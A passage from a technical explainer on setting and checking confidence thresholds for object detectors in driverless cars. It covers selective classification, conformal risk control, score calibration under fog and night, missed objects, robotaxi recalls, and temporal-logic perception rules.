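Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, trace the confidence threshold to a 1957 paper by Chow on the reject option, which lets a classifier decline to answer when it is unsure. Their approach, selective classification, doesn't require setting penalties for errors and refusals. It adds a rule that accepts the classifier's answer if the confidence score is at least *θ* and otherwise returns "don't know". Coverage is the share of inputs that the classifier answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Raising *θ* usually reduces both.

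Unlike the cost rule, this approach doesn't need the scores to be probabilities, as long as right answers tend to score higher than wrong ones. The 2017 paper therefore uses the top softmax score, even though it may not be calibrated. An algorithm tries different thresholds on a set of labelled examples. For each one, it counts the errors among the accepted answers and calculates how high the true error rate could plausibly be. It looks for the lowest threshold that keeps this upper limit below the target.

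The researchers tested the algorithm on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. The network was wrong on about 6.5% of images when it had to answer every time. They used about 5,000 images to choose each threshold and another 5,000 to test it. For a target error of 5%, the network answered 96% of the test images. For 2% it answered 85%, and for 1% it answered 79%, with a measured error of 0.92%.

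The last step shows that the threshold also rejects many correct labels. Without it, the network would mislabel about 650 of 10,000 images. With the 1% threshold, it declines to label about 2,140 images and mislabels only about 70 of the rest. This avoids about 570 errors, but the network would have labeled about three-quarters of the declined images correctly. In a car, those would be false alarms by the monitor. CIFAR-10 is also far easier than a dark road, since each image shows one object and the test images come from the same collection as the images used to choose the threshold.

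*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two possible goals. Engineers can fix an acceptable error rate and maximize coverage, the share of inputs the model answers, or they can fix the coverage and minimize the error rate. *SelectiveNet* does the second, training the classifier and its rejection rule together for a chosen coverage. A safety requirement usually fixes the error rate, but engineers also need to consider coverage, because a car that slows down for every third object isn't practical.

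Selective risk suits a trust threshold, but it would be dangerous as the only measure for an output threshold because it counts errors only among the answers the system gives. A detector could report one obvious lorry, delete the boxes around three pedestrians and still have a selective risk of zero. An output threshold also needs a measure that counts the objects it deletes.

### From a miss budget to a threshold

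Conformal risk control, the method that Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced, can limit misses directly. An engineer chooses a miss budget *α*, such as 0.2, and the method finds a threshold that keeps the average share of missed objects within it. In the version that Taylor and colleagues use for detectors, it works as follows:

1. Collect *n* labelled images that played no part in training the detector. These are the calibration images.
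2. For each image *i* and each possible threshold *τ*, calculate the loss *L*ᵢ(*τ*). This is the share of real objects in the image that have no matching box with a score of at least *τ*. If an image contains five cars and the detector finds four of them, the loss is 0.2.
3. Average the losses of all *n* images to get *R*(*τ*).
4. Choose the highest threshold for which *n*/(*n* + 1) × *R*(*τ*) + 1/(*n* + 1) ≤ *α*.

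The formula adds one imaginary image on which the detector misses everything. With 99 calibration images and a budget of 0.2, the condition is 0.99 × *R*(*τ*) + 0.01 ≤ 0.2, so *R*(*τ*), the average miss rate on the calibration images, can be at most 0.19/0.99, or about 0.192. This limit is slightly below the budget to allow for the chance that the calibration images were easier than the next one. With 999 images, the limit rises to about 0.199.

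This correction matters much more for small budgets. It uses up 1/(*n* + 1) whatever the size of the budget, so 99 images can't support a budget below 0.01, however well the detector performs. A budget of one miss in 10,000 would need at least 9,999 images, even if the detector missed nothing in them.

In return, the method guarantees that the expected loss on a new image is at most *α*. The proof assumes that the calibration images and the new image are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. If someone knew the losses of all 100 images, including the new one, they could choose the highest threshold that kept the average loss at or below 0.2. The new image is equally likely to be any of the 100, so its expected loss would also be at most 0.2. Nobody knows the new image's loss in advance, so the method assumes the worst possible value, 1.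 This gives the same threshold or a lower one, and lowering the threshold never increases the share of missed objects, so the guarantee still holds.

The method also isn't needlessly strict, because under some further conditions the expected loss is at least *α* − 2/(*n* + 1), which is 0.18 in the example. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on COCO, a collection of photographs that often show several kinds of object. They used 4,000 images to cap the share of object classes that a network missed at 10%, and repeated the test with 1,000 random splits of the data. The missed share averaged 9.96%, with a standard deviation of about half a percentage point, so many splits were slightly above 10%.

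That is consistent with the guarantee, which covers only the average over all possible calibration sets and new images. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states the guarantee with the same qualification. An engineer with only one calibration set may get a threshold that misses more objects than the budget allows. Even a threshold that meets the budget overall may miss almost nothing at noon and half of all objects at dusk. The loss also treats all objects in an image alike, so a pedestrian 10 m away counts no more than a distant car.

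Exchangeability is hard to satisfy on the road. A hundred frames from one drive show much the same street in the same light, so they give far less information than a hundred frames from different drives. When a car drives into fog, the next few frames will also show fog. Angelopoulos and colleagues showed that when the new image comes from a different distribution, the limit on expected loss rises by the sum of the distances between that distribution and the distribution of each calibration image. A distance of 0 means the two distributions are identical, and 1 means they don't overlap. With 99 calibration images, a distance of just 0.01 for each raises the limit from 0.2 to 1.19, which guarantees nothing because the loss cannot exceed 1.

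*Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) gives less weight to calibration examples that probably differ from the new one. Taylor and colleagues object that nobody knows in practice how much the examples differ, so the weights have to be guessed.

The proof also assumes that the loss never increases as the threshold falls. Misses meet this condition, but precision does not, because lowering the threshold adds both real and false boxes. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without this condition, the true loss can exceed the budget by almost any amount. Two recent papers partly relax it. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the guarantee depends on stability, meaning roughly that one additional example barely changes the chosen threshold. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) shows that the budget holds approximately if the engineer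 has enough calibration images for the number of thresholds compared.

The same method can set a monitor's trust threshold. The loss is 1 if the monitor trusts a wrong label and 0 otherwise. Raising the threshold never increases this loss, so the engineer looks for the lowest threshold that meets the budget. The guarantee covers the share of all labels that are both wrong and trusted, but not selective risk, which is the error rate among trusted labels, because a higher threshold also excludes correct labels and can increase that rate.

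### Calibrating the detector's own threshold

Conformal methods for object detection haven't always counted missed objects. *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control* (2023) applied such methods to railway signals. According to Taylor and colleagues, it left the detector's threshold at 0.3 and calibrated how much to enlarge each box to cover the signal. If the detector finds nothing in an image, there is no box to enlarge, and for two of the three detectors no margin could meet the budget. Other methods guarantee the quality of the boxes that match a real object and ignore the rest.

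Sequential conformal risk control (SeqCRC), a method by Andéol and colleagues, calibrates the detector's confidence threshold as well. It sets the threshold first, then uses the remaining boxes to choose how much to enlarge them and how many classes to list for each one. The order matters because deleting a box changes which boxes remain to cover the real objects.

The first step accounts for undetected objects only by comparing the number of boxes with the number of real objects. One of the two proposed losses is 1 if the detector keeps fewer boxes than there are real objects, and 0 otherwise. The other is the size of the shortfall as a share of the real objects. Both ignore where the boxes are. If an image contains three pedestrians and the detector places two boxes on pedestrians and one on a lamp post, both losses are zero. The later steps partly correct for this by pairing every real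 object with the nearest remaining box. The third pedestrian is then paired with a box in the wrong place, which increases the margin that the method needs.

Andéol and colleagues calibrated SeqCRC on 2,500 COCO images and tested it on another 2,500. With a budget of 0.02 for the first step, the DETR detector kept an average of 26 boxes per image under the stricter loss and 19 under the looser one. The measured losses were 0.019 and 0.018, respectively.

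How useful the later steps were depended heavily on how the method paired objects with boxes. Pairing them by position gave boxes that needed almost no enlargement, but the lists contained 44 of COCO's 80 classes on average. Pairing them by class gave lists of about one class, but boxes about 15 times their original width and height. A mixture of the two gave boxes 1.4 times the original size and lists of about nine classes. All three results meet the budget, but a planner could do little with a list of 44 classes.

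Taylor and colleagues repeated four of the YOLOv8x experiments with the published code. The number of boxes and the length of the class lists were close to the original results, but the boxes needed much less enlargement, 1.3 times instead of 3.9 in one case. Taylor and colleagues suspect that the published code misplaces boxes when it processes several images at once, though they confirmed this only for one configuration on a small subset. The problem does not seem to affect the output threshold.

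SeqCRC provides no guarantee about false alarms. Andéol and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that replacing a loss that rises and falls with an upper bound that only falls, the usual method for such losses, generally fails for precision.

### One threshold for each kind of weather

A preprint by Taylor and colleagues, which may not have been peer reviewed yet, shows how much a miss budget can increase false alarms. They used YOLOv8x without retraining it for driving and calibrated its output threshold separately for each kind of weather. They replaced SeqCRC's box counts with the stricter loss from the steps above, in which an object counts as found only if a box of the right general type overlaps it sufficiently. The types were person, two-wheeler and vehicle, so confusing a car with a truck didn't count as a miss.

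The miss budget was 0.2. The test sets were DAWN, which contains traffic images taken in fog, rain, snow and sand, and BDD100K, a much larger collection of driving images.

| Test conditions | Threshold | Share of objects missed | False alarms per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAWN, fog | one for all weather | 0.251 | not given |
| DAWN, each kind of weather | separate | 0.188 to 0.194 | 1.6 to 6.2 |
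| BDD100K, night | calibrated on clear days | 0.28 to 0.36 | not given |
| BDD100K, night | separate | within the budget | 43 to 117 |

With a single threshold for DAWN, the miss rate in fog exceeded the budget in 98% of 200 random splits. Separate thresholds for each kind of weather brought it back to just under 0.2, about what the formula predicts. DAWN has only about 190 to 260 usable images for each kind of weather, and half of them were used for calibration, so the formula allows an average miss rate of 0.191 to 0.194.

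At night, the method met the same budget only by producing up to 117 false boxes per image. At 10 frames per second, that would be more than a thousand false boxes every second. No planner could treat each one as an obstacle, though filtering over several frames would remove some of them. Even with this many false boxes, the detector misses up to a fifth of the objects in an average image. The car may detect them in other frames, but an object that is hard to detect in one frame is often hard to detect in the next.

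The method also depends on identifying the weather correctly. The researchers tried to estimate it from the camera image, but their estimators could not reliably identify fog. If the car misidentifies the weather, it uses the wrong threshold and the guarantee no longer applies.

The miss budget does not limit the number of false alarms, so Taylor and colleagues propose setting how many false alarms count as much as one miss instead. This number, which they call a "dial", is the *λ* of the cost rule. The simple version has one output threshold for each *λ*, chosen to minimise the total cost on 21,831 training images from BDD100K. A more complex version estimates the probability that each box is real from 68 features, including its size, its position and the scores of competing classes, and keeps the box if the probability is at least 1/(1 + *λ*).

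Parts of this approach have already been tested. On BDD100K images not used for fitting, the estimated probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by an average of only 0.11 percentage points. On DAWN's foggy images, the estimates were too low. The threshold for *λ* = 10 is 9.1%, but 17% of the foggy boxes with estimates near that value were real, so the threshold removes boxes that should be kept.

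Separate thresholds for each kind of weather also brought no real gain when false alarms were given a fixed weight. The weighted total of misses and false alarms was between 0.98 and 1.03 times that of a single threshold. This is consistent with the earlier result. Separate thresholds do keep misses within the budget at night, but at any moderate *λ* the extra false alarms outweigh the misses avoided. Whether a car needs a separate night threshold therefore depends on whether its safety requirement sets a fixed miss rate or assigns a weight to each miss.

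The main evaluation has not yet been done. It will compare the dial's total cost with that of simpler thresholds on BDD100K and DAWN, and examine how the result changes with the amount of training data and the size of the detector. The researchers also plan to apply conformal risk control to *λ* itself, so that the car would use either the user's setting or the one required to meet the miss budget, whichever is more cautious. Until they do, the dial offers no guarantee about misses.

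Even with the threshold at 0.001, YOLOv8x produced no matching box for 11% to 18% of the objects, so no choice of threshold could bring the miss rate below that level.

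## When is a high or low score misleading?

The cost rule works only if the scores are calibrated, and a calibration that works in clear weather or in one city can fail in other weather or another city. Even well-calibrated scores don't show whether the detector missed an object, or how dangerous an object is.

### Measuring calibration

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Engineers take labelled examples that played no part in training, group the network's outputs into bins by score, and compare each bin's average score with the share of its labels that are right. The ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of labels in each bin:

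ECE = Σₖ (*n*ₖ/*n*) × |*s*ₖ − *a*ₖ|

Here *n*ₖ is the number of labels in bin *k*, *n* is the total number of labels, *s*ₖ is the bin's average score and *a*ₖ is the share of its labels that are correct. The table shows the calculation for 1,000 labels from a hypothetical classifier.

| Score | Labels | Average score | Share right | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 100 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
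| 0.50 to 0.75 | 200 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| 0.75 to 0.90 | 200 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.030 |
| 0.90 to 1.00 | 500 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.030 |

The ECE is 0.085, and the scores are too high in every bin. With a trust threshold of 0.9, the monitor would accept the 500 labels in the last row. If their average score of 0.96 were accurate, 20 of them would be wrong, but 50 are.

A low expected calibration error (ECE) does not guarantee a useful threshold. A classifier that is right 60% of the time and gives every label a score of 0.60 has an ECE of zero, but no threshold can separate its right labels from its wrong ones.

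*Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) applied a version of this measure to two 3D detectors, one using six cameras and the other lidar. It tested them on nuScenes, a public collection of city driving recordings, and counted a box as correct if its centre was close enough to a real object's centre. Averaged over the object classes, the calibration error was 8.6% for the camera detector and 15.5% for the lidar detector. The lidar detector was more accurate, so a better detector doesn't necessarily have more trustworthy scores.

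They also used a stricter measure, which Oksuz and colleagues proposed in 2023. This measure gives a box less credit the further it lies from the object's true position. By this measure the camera detector's error was 27%, and no correction brought it below 22%. A score can therefore be a fair guide to whether an object exists but a poor one to whether the box is in the right place.

Neural networks tend to be overconfident, and Penso (2025), in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, attributes this partly to their training. Training rewards a higher score for the right class even when the network already classifies the example correctly. Scores on the training examples can therefore keep rising after the network stops getting better at classifying new ones.

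### Correcting the scores

The best-known correction is temperature scaling, from a 2017 paper by Guo and colleagues. It divides all the raw outputs by one number, the temperature *T*, before the softmax layer turns them into scores. A temperature above 1 brings the scores closer together. For the object at 60 m, doubling the raw outputs would raise the top score from 0.40 to 0.51 and a temperature of 2 would bring it back to 0.40, but the label would be pedestrian either way.

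Engineers choose *T* using labelled examples that the network did not train on. They pick the value that minimizes the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the score of the correct class. This penalty is 0.1 when the correct class scores 0.9 and 4.6 when it scores 0.01, so confident errors raise the average a lot.

For a detector with sigmoid scores, applying a single temperature has the same effect as moving the threshold. With *T* = 2, an original score of 0.84 becomes 0.70, so a trust threshold of 0.70 on the corrected scores flags the same labels as a threshold of 0.84 on the original ones. The correction makes the threshold's value accurate, but it doesn't make right and wrong labels easier to tell apart.

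Correcting each class separately can work better than applying one correction to all classes, because it can lower the scores for cyclists without changing those for cars. In tests by Beemelmanns and colleagues, a single temperature reduced the camera detector's calibration error only from 8.6% to 7.9%, while one temperature per class reduced it to 5.3%. Isotonic regression replaces the temperature formula with a step function, fitted to the data, that converts each score into the share of boxes with similar scores that were right. Fitted separately for each class, it reduced the error to 3.0% for the camera detector and 1.9% for the lidar detector.

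More elaborate methods did worse. Averaging the outputs of six separately trained networks left the error about the same, as did two methods that build calibration into training. In a 2024 analysis, Kuzucu and colleagues also found that carefully tuned corrections after training can beat training-time methods. On familiar data, engineers can therefore calibrate a modern detector quite well with a simple correction, as long as each class gets its own.

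### Fog, night and another city

All of these corrections convert an original score into a new one, and the conversion stays fixed once the car is on the road. Suppose boxes scoring 0.8 contained a real object 70% of the time in the calibration data. The correction then turns every 0.8 into 0.7. If only half of these boxes contain a real object in fog, the corrected score is still 0.7, because the correction's only input is the original score.

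Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions on the road and those in the calibration data. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença, 2026) lists several causes. Weather, lighting and a change of sensor alter how everything looks. Places also differ in street layout, crowding and how common each class of object is.

A change in how common each kind of object is can spoil calibration even if every object looks the same as before. Suppose that 80% of the objects labelled "cyclist" with a certain score really are cyclists, or four right labels for every wrong one. In a city with half as many cyclists and the same number of things that resemble them, there are only two right labels for every wrong one, so the share that is right falls to 67% although the score hasn't changed.

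To measure the effect, Beemelmanns and colleagues added ten kinds of artificial corruption to the nuScenes recordings, at three levels of severity. They also trained and calibrated the camera detector on recordings from Boston and tested it on recordings from Singapore. The table gives the calibration error in per cent, and the last row shows the error when a signal for how familiar each object is has been added.

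| Correction | Camera, familiar data | Lidar, familiar data | Camera, corrupted data | Lidar, corrupted data | Camera, Boston to Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 | 15.5 | 13.0 | 22.5 | 10.1 |
| One temperature for all classes | 7.9 | 10.1 | 12.3 | 15.8 | not given |
| One temperature per class | 5.3 | 7.8 | 10.3 | 13.4 | 8.5 |
| Isotonic regression per class | 3.0 | 1.9 | 7.4 | 7.1 | 5.1 |
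| The same, with familiarity | 3.0 | 1.8 | 7.2 | 6.9 | 3.6 |

Under corruption, isotonic regression for each class still removes nearly half of the camera detector's error. A single correction for all classes leaves that detector close to its uncorrected state, which is what the researchers report for the ordinary corrections in general. Even with isotonic regression for each class, the remaining error is about two and a half times as large as on familiar data for the camera detector and almost four times as large for the lidar detector.

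The familiarity signal comes from inside the detector, which represents each possible object as a list of 256 numbers. The researchers collected these lists for objects that the detector had found correctly in its training data and estimated how densely they cluster in each region. An object whose list falls in a sparse region is unlike those that the detector learned to recognise. In the version that uses temperature scaling, the temperature for each object is

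*T* × (1 + *γ* tanh(*s* × *d*))

where *d* measures how far the object's density is from the average in the calibration data, and *s* is a sensitivity fitted to that data. The tanh function stays between −1 and 1, so the temperature can change by at most a fraction *γ*, however strange the object is.

The aim is to give unfamiliar objects a higher temperature, which pulls sigmoid scores towards 0.5. Doubling the temperature would lower a label's score from 0.90 to 0.75 and raise a box's score from 0.20 to 0.33. Both changes would make the car more cautious, because the label would fall below a trust threshold of 0.9 and count as unresolved, while the box would rise above an output threshold of 0.25 and be kept.

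Familiarity clearly helped in Singapore but barely helped with corrupted data. It also adds a component with 2.1 million learned parameters, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a monitor should be simple enough to verify. A smaller density model ran about 15 times faster and did almost as well.

We can't tell from these tests how far to trust a score of 0.9 in real fog. The corruptions were artificial, and each result averages the error over all boxes above a series of cut-offs from 0.05 to 0.60. The researchers stopped at 0.60 because rare classes have too few boxes with higher scores. The average could therefore hide a large error among the highest-scoring boxes, which are the ones a trust threshold lets through.

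Shift can also make a detector underconfident. In the weather study of YOLOv8x, the estimated probabilities were too low in fog, so an engineer can't compensate for shift by subtracting a safety margin from every score. The most dependable remedy is to calibrate on labelled data from the conditions in which the car will drive. Some methods are meant to recalibrate a network for new conditions without labels. Penso tested such methods on general image collections rather than driving data and found that they often fail when the conditions differ greatly.

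### Unfamiliar objects and confident errors

An object that belongs to none of the known classes is a harder case. Suppose a deer is standing in the road and the classifier knows only pedestrians, cyclists, vehicles and debris. The deer resembles none of them, so all the raw outputs are low: −4 for pedestrian, −6 for cyclist and −7 for each of the other two. Softmax turns these into scores of 0.81, 0.11, 0.04 and 0.04.

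The pedestrian score is high because softmax depends only on the differences between the raw outputs. Adding 10 to all four would give the same scores. The scores therefore don't show that the evidence for every class was weak, and a temperature fitted on known classes can't be relied on to restore that information.

A sigmoid layer scores each class separately, so it would give the deer only 0.02 for pedestrian and even less for the other classes. These scores better reflect that the deer fits none of the classes, but a detector with an output threshold of 0.25 would leave the deer out of its output. A sigmoid layer can also give an unfamiliar object a high score if the object shares enough features with a known class.

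The usual response is out-of-distribution detection, such as the familiarity signal. It tests whether an input resembles the training data, rather than which class it belongs to. A monitor could mark the deer as unresolved because its list of numbers lies far from those of real pedestrians, even though "pedestrian" scores 0.81. Beemelmanns and colleagues show that the signal falls steadily as they brighten the camera images, but they did not test it on kinds of object missing from the training data.

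An out-of-distribution detector only measures whether an input is unfamiliar, and an unfamiliar input doesn't always lead to a wrong output. A classifier may correctly label someone in a carnival costume as a pedestrian even if nobody in the training data looked similar, and flagging that label would be a false alarm. The classifier may also label a cyclist half hidden behind a van as a vehicle, and the detector would miss that error because such scenes are common in driving data. Engineers should therefore judge the detector by how many wrong outputs it catches, rather than by how well it recognises unfamiliar scenes.

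A high-confidence prediction can be wrong even in an ordinary scene. On 8 April 2025, an empty Zoox robotaxi collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas, injuring nobody. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), which Zoox filed, the software fault arose at speeds above 40 mph when another vehicle crept out of a driveway towards the robotaxi's lane and then stopped. The software could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the vehicle would keep going, and plan the robotaxi's path accordingly. By the time the prediction proved wrong, it could be too late to avoid a collision.

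This error concerned another car's movement rather than its class, but the same problem can occur with labels. A threshold does not catch an error made with high confidence, and a test of familiarity does not help much because a car in a driveway is a common sight. Zoox kept its driverless cars off roads with speed limits above 40 mph until it had updated the software. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) uses the term "silent failure" for cases like this, in which a system acts with high apparent confidence on a wrong picture of the world.

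People can also deliberately alter what the sensors receive so that the network gives a wrong answer with a high score.

### Objects without a score

A threshold can only test an object that has a score. Many detectors first propose places where an object might be, then classify each proposal and refine its box. Others have no separate proposal stage but start from a fixed set of candidate positions, which play the same role. Deshmukh and colleagues write the result for an image *x* as

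*P*(*y* | *x*) = ∫ *P*(*y* | *b*, *x*) *P*(*b* | *x*) d*b*

where *b* stands for the proposals and *y* for the final boxes and labels. The second factor in the integral describes which proposals the detector makes, and the first describes what it does with them. If fog makes a proposal around a pedestrian very unlikely, the second factor is close to zero there. Better classification or calibration improves only the first factor, so it can't bring the pedestrian back.

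Calibration measures don't show missed objects, because they count only the boxes the detector reports. Suppose a set of foggy images contains 100 pedestrians. The detector reports 50 boxes, each with a score of 0.8, and 40 of them are right. Its calibration error is zero, but it has missed 60 pedestrians. This measure would also leave out the objects for which YOLOv8x produced no box even at a threshold of 0.001.

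Deshmukh and colleagues therefore treat the share of real objects covered by a proposal as a separate requirement alongside calibration. Engineers can test it for each kind of weather before the car goes into service, but they need labelled data. On the road, the monitor needs evidence from a source other than the detector, such as a geometric check of the lidar points.

Independent evidence can also come too late. One fault could cause a Zoox car to lose track of a person lying beside it. NHTSA's recall report on the fault mentions a separate system that detects impacts and alerts remote staff, but that system would help only after the car had hit the person.

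### Confidence and danger

A score measures how sure the network is about what an object is, not how much harm the object could cause or suffer. *Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis* (Dwedar, Hafez and colleagues, 2026) compares confidence with risk in a laboratory, using a four-legged robot and a small wheeled one rather than driverless cars. A vision-language model, which describes images in text, found people, chairs and cabinets in the camera images and gave most of them a confidence score. The system also calculated a risk score for each decision cycle, 30 times a second.

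The lowest confidence in each cycle had a correlation of 0.301 with risk, so it explained 9.1% of the variation in risk (the squared correlation). Distance to the nearest obstacle had a correlation of −0.607 with risk and explained 36.8%.

The first correlation is positive, so risk tended to be higher when the model was more confident. Much of this is due to people, who had the highest average confidence (0.87) and were also the closest (0.91 m on average). Cabinets were about as close, but their average confidence was only 0.61. A rule that kept a wider distance from low-confidence objects would have given cabinets more room than people.

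The exact percentages deserve little weight, because the recordings lasted only 65 seconds in total and consecutive cycles at 30 per second are nearly identical. The risk figure was the system's own score rather than a count of collisions. If that score was calculated partly from distance, some of the link between distance and risk comes from the calculation itself. The pattern is still plausible for cars, because a pedestrian in front of the bumper fills more of the image than one far away and is easier to recognise.

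The remedy is to use confidence as one input to the response, not the only one. Dwedar and colleagues surround each obstacle with a safety buffer whose radius is the sum of five terms: the robot's size, the error in its own position, the uncertainty of perception, the distance it could travel during processing delays, and a fixed margin. Confidence affects only the perception term, which also includes the error in projecting the object from the image onto the floor. For 89 of the 973 detections, the model gave no usable score. The system kept these obstacles and assumed the greatest uncertainty for them, since deleting them would have removed real objects from the map.

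In an example from Or, who runs a company called STATE16, a warehouse robot moving at 1.2 m/s travels 0.30 m before it reacts and another 0.45 m while braking. With a margin of 0.20 m, it needs 0.95 m of clear floor. If something blocks its view and it can confirm only 0.80 m of clear floor, it should not go ahead, however confident its model is.

### Hazards that may not appear as an object

The laboratory tests also included a hazard with no object to score, a descending staircase that the robot faced for 12 seconds. A check for collisions would have let the robot drive forward in all 361 cycles because no obstacle was in the way. A separate check that the robot stayed on floor it could safely cross rejected every attempt.

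Several recalls of driverless cars in 2026 concerned similar hazards. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed, covers 3,871 robotaxis capable of driverless freeway driving. Six times in April, Waymo cars in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between closure cones into freeway lanes with active construction.

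Waymo says the software may have put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. If the priorities were at fault, perception may have been entirely correct, leaving no perception error for a confidence threshold to catch. If the software failed to recognise the zone, a threshold might still not have helped, because a construction zone is an arrangement of signs, cones and closed lanes. A detector can give every cone a score of 0.95 without the software concluding that the lane is closed.

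As part of its remedy, Waymo made its cars slow down when they detect that they may be in a construction zone. This resembles a timeout or a trust threshold in that the car responds before the detection is certain. The update also improved the recognition of construction zones and gave them higher priority. Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June and had updated all the affected cars by 29 June.

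In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports that the department called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". The department said three of them had entered closed construction zones in Burlingame on separate occasions. Waymo stopped driving on freeways throughout the United States and filed a new recall on 19 November. The next day, the company said it was still working on the remedy and that the closed-lane events had caused no reported collisions or injuries, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Neither outlet explains whether the June update had failed or a different fault was responsible.

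NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) describes an empty Zoox robotaxi that encountered heavy smoke on 20 June. The smoke hid the scene of a fire where emergency crews were working. The Next Web's *Amazon’s Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke* places the scene in Las Vegas. The car drove into the smoke, then braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It reversed out with guidance from a remote operator, and the crews put out cones only afterwards. Nobody was hurt. Zoox found no other event of this kind, but it recalled all 105 cars and released new software on 15 July.

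A score threshold can fail in smoke because smoke has no clear edges for a detector to put a box around, and because it can hide people and vehicles, which then produce no boxes either. A car that treats an absence of detections as an empty road would drive on. A more suitable monitor would check how far the sensors can currently detect objects and limit the car's speed to match. Zoox's software could already detect heavy smoke to some extent. The update improved both detection and response, but the filing contains no explanation of how.

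Neither Waymo's filing on construction zones nor Zoox's on smoke contains any confidence scores, and both leave the cause field blank, so we can't tell from them whether a threshold would have prevented any of these events. The filings are still evidence that such events matter to regulators. In July, Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) reported that the top US road-safety official saw a "clear pattern" of driverless cars getting in the way of police and other emergency workers.

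A car may also respond unsafely to a hazard it has detected. Waymo recalled its cars in May because, on faster roads, they might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that could be impassable, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Changing the confidence threshold would not make the car stop in that situation, because it has already recognised the danger.

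## How is a time-bounded rule written and checked?

A time-bounded rule tests a sequence of frames, while a confidence threshold tests each frame separately. The rule can therefore flag an object whose label keeps changing, even if every confidence score is high. For example, a rule from Hekmatnejad and colleagues requires a new object to get a class within one second and keep it until the object disappears. Uber's classifier would have broken this rule in Tempe.

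That sentence leaves open whether the label may change during the first second and whether the second starts again if the tracker loses the object. Two engineers could program the rule differently and both claim to have followed it. Hekmatnejad and colleagues therefore write the rule in Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic (STPL), a formal language they designed for requirements on perception systems.

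### From a sentence to a formula

Temporal logic adds symbols for time to ordinary logic. The symbol □ ("always") means that a statement is true in this frame and every later one, and ◇ ("eventually") means that it is true in this frame or some later one. The statement "◇ (the object has a class)" is true if the object ever gets a class, however long that takes.

A clock variable adds the deadline. When the object appears, the variable *x* stores the time. If *t* is the current time, then *t* − *x* is how long ago the object appeared, and the requirement becomes

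◇ (*t* − *x* ≤ 1 and the object has a class)

A frame can contain any number of objects, and the requirement has to hold for all of them. STPL uses ∀*o*@*x* to mean "for every object *o* in this frame, with the current time stored in *x*". Putting □ in front applies the requirement to every frame, so it also covers objects that appear later. In slightly simplified notation, the first half of the rule is

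□ ∀*o*@*x* (if *o* has no class, then ◇ (*t* − *x* ≤ 1 and *o* has a class))

The second half requires the object to keep its class:

□ ∀*o*@*x* (if *o* has a class, then □ (while *o* is present, it has the class it had at time *x*))

The logic recognises *o* in later frames by its track identity.

Under the formula, the one-second allowance applies only to an object that has no class. Once the classifier assigns a class, the second half of the formula forbids any change. A softmax classifier always assigns a class in the first frame, so it gets no allowance. In the running example, the label changes from "pedestrian" to "cyclist" after 0.1 seconds, which breaks the rule. An engineer could give the classifier the full second by adding a trust threshold and treating any label that scores below, say, 0.7 as no class.

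Hekmatnejad and colleagues checked the rule on six KITTI frames in which an object's class changes from cyclist to pedestrian. The frames cover 0.2 seconds, much less than the deadline, but the data violated the rule because every object had a class from the start.

Writing a rule as a formula can also introduce mistakes. Under the first half of the published formula, if an object starts without a class, then from some point within the first second it must be present and have a class in every frame. A pedestrian who gets a class in time and later walks out of view therefore breaks the rule, although the original sentence applies only until the object disappears. The simplified version above avoids this mistake.

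The looser version of the rule requires the right class in at least four frames out of five, so checking it requires ground truth. A car on the road doesn't have ground truth and can check only whether at least four of the last five labels agree. This is a persistence rule, which accepts a label only after it appears in at least *M* of the last *N* frames. Four "cyclist" labels and one stray "pedestrian" pass this check, but a label that alternates in every frame never does, because no class then appears more than three times in five frames.

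### Why the rule needs a deadline

If the rule required only that the label eventually settle, no finite recording could settle whether the system had obeyed it while the object was still in view. A label that had flickered for a minute might settle in the next frame, and a label that had settled might change again. The rule would lack monitorability, the property that observing a system for long enough can produce a definite verdict.

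Software that checks finished recordings can return a verdict on the rule "from some point on, the object always has a class", but the verdict means little because it depends entirely on the last frame. A recording that ended one frame earlier could give the opposite result.

A one-second deadline lets the monitor settle the first half of the rule permanently. That half is broken if an object goes a full second without a class, and satisfied if the object gets one in time. The second half, which requires the class to stay the same, is broken as soon as the class changes, but the monitor can't confirm it until the object disappears. This is acceptable in a car because the monitor has to report violations and doesn't need to certify that a label will never change.

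### When the verdict arrives

The formula depends on what happens later, so the monitor may not be able to evaluate it immediately. When an unclassified object first appears, the first half of the rule is neither true nor false. It becomes true as soon as the object is classified, or false if one second passes without a classification.

PerceMon, the monitoring tool that Balakrishnan and colleagues tested in simulation, stores frames in a buffer and checks each one once the later frames that the rule requires have arrived. At 10 frames per second, a rule that requires frames from up to one second later can therefore delay each result by 10 frames, during which a car moving at 20 m/s travels 20 m.

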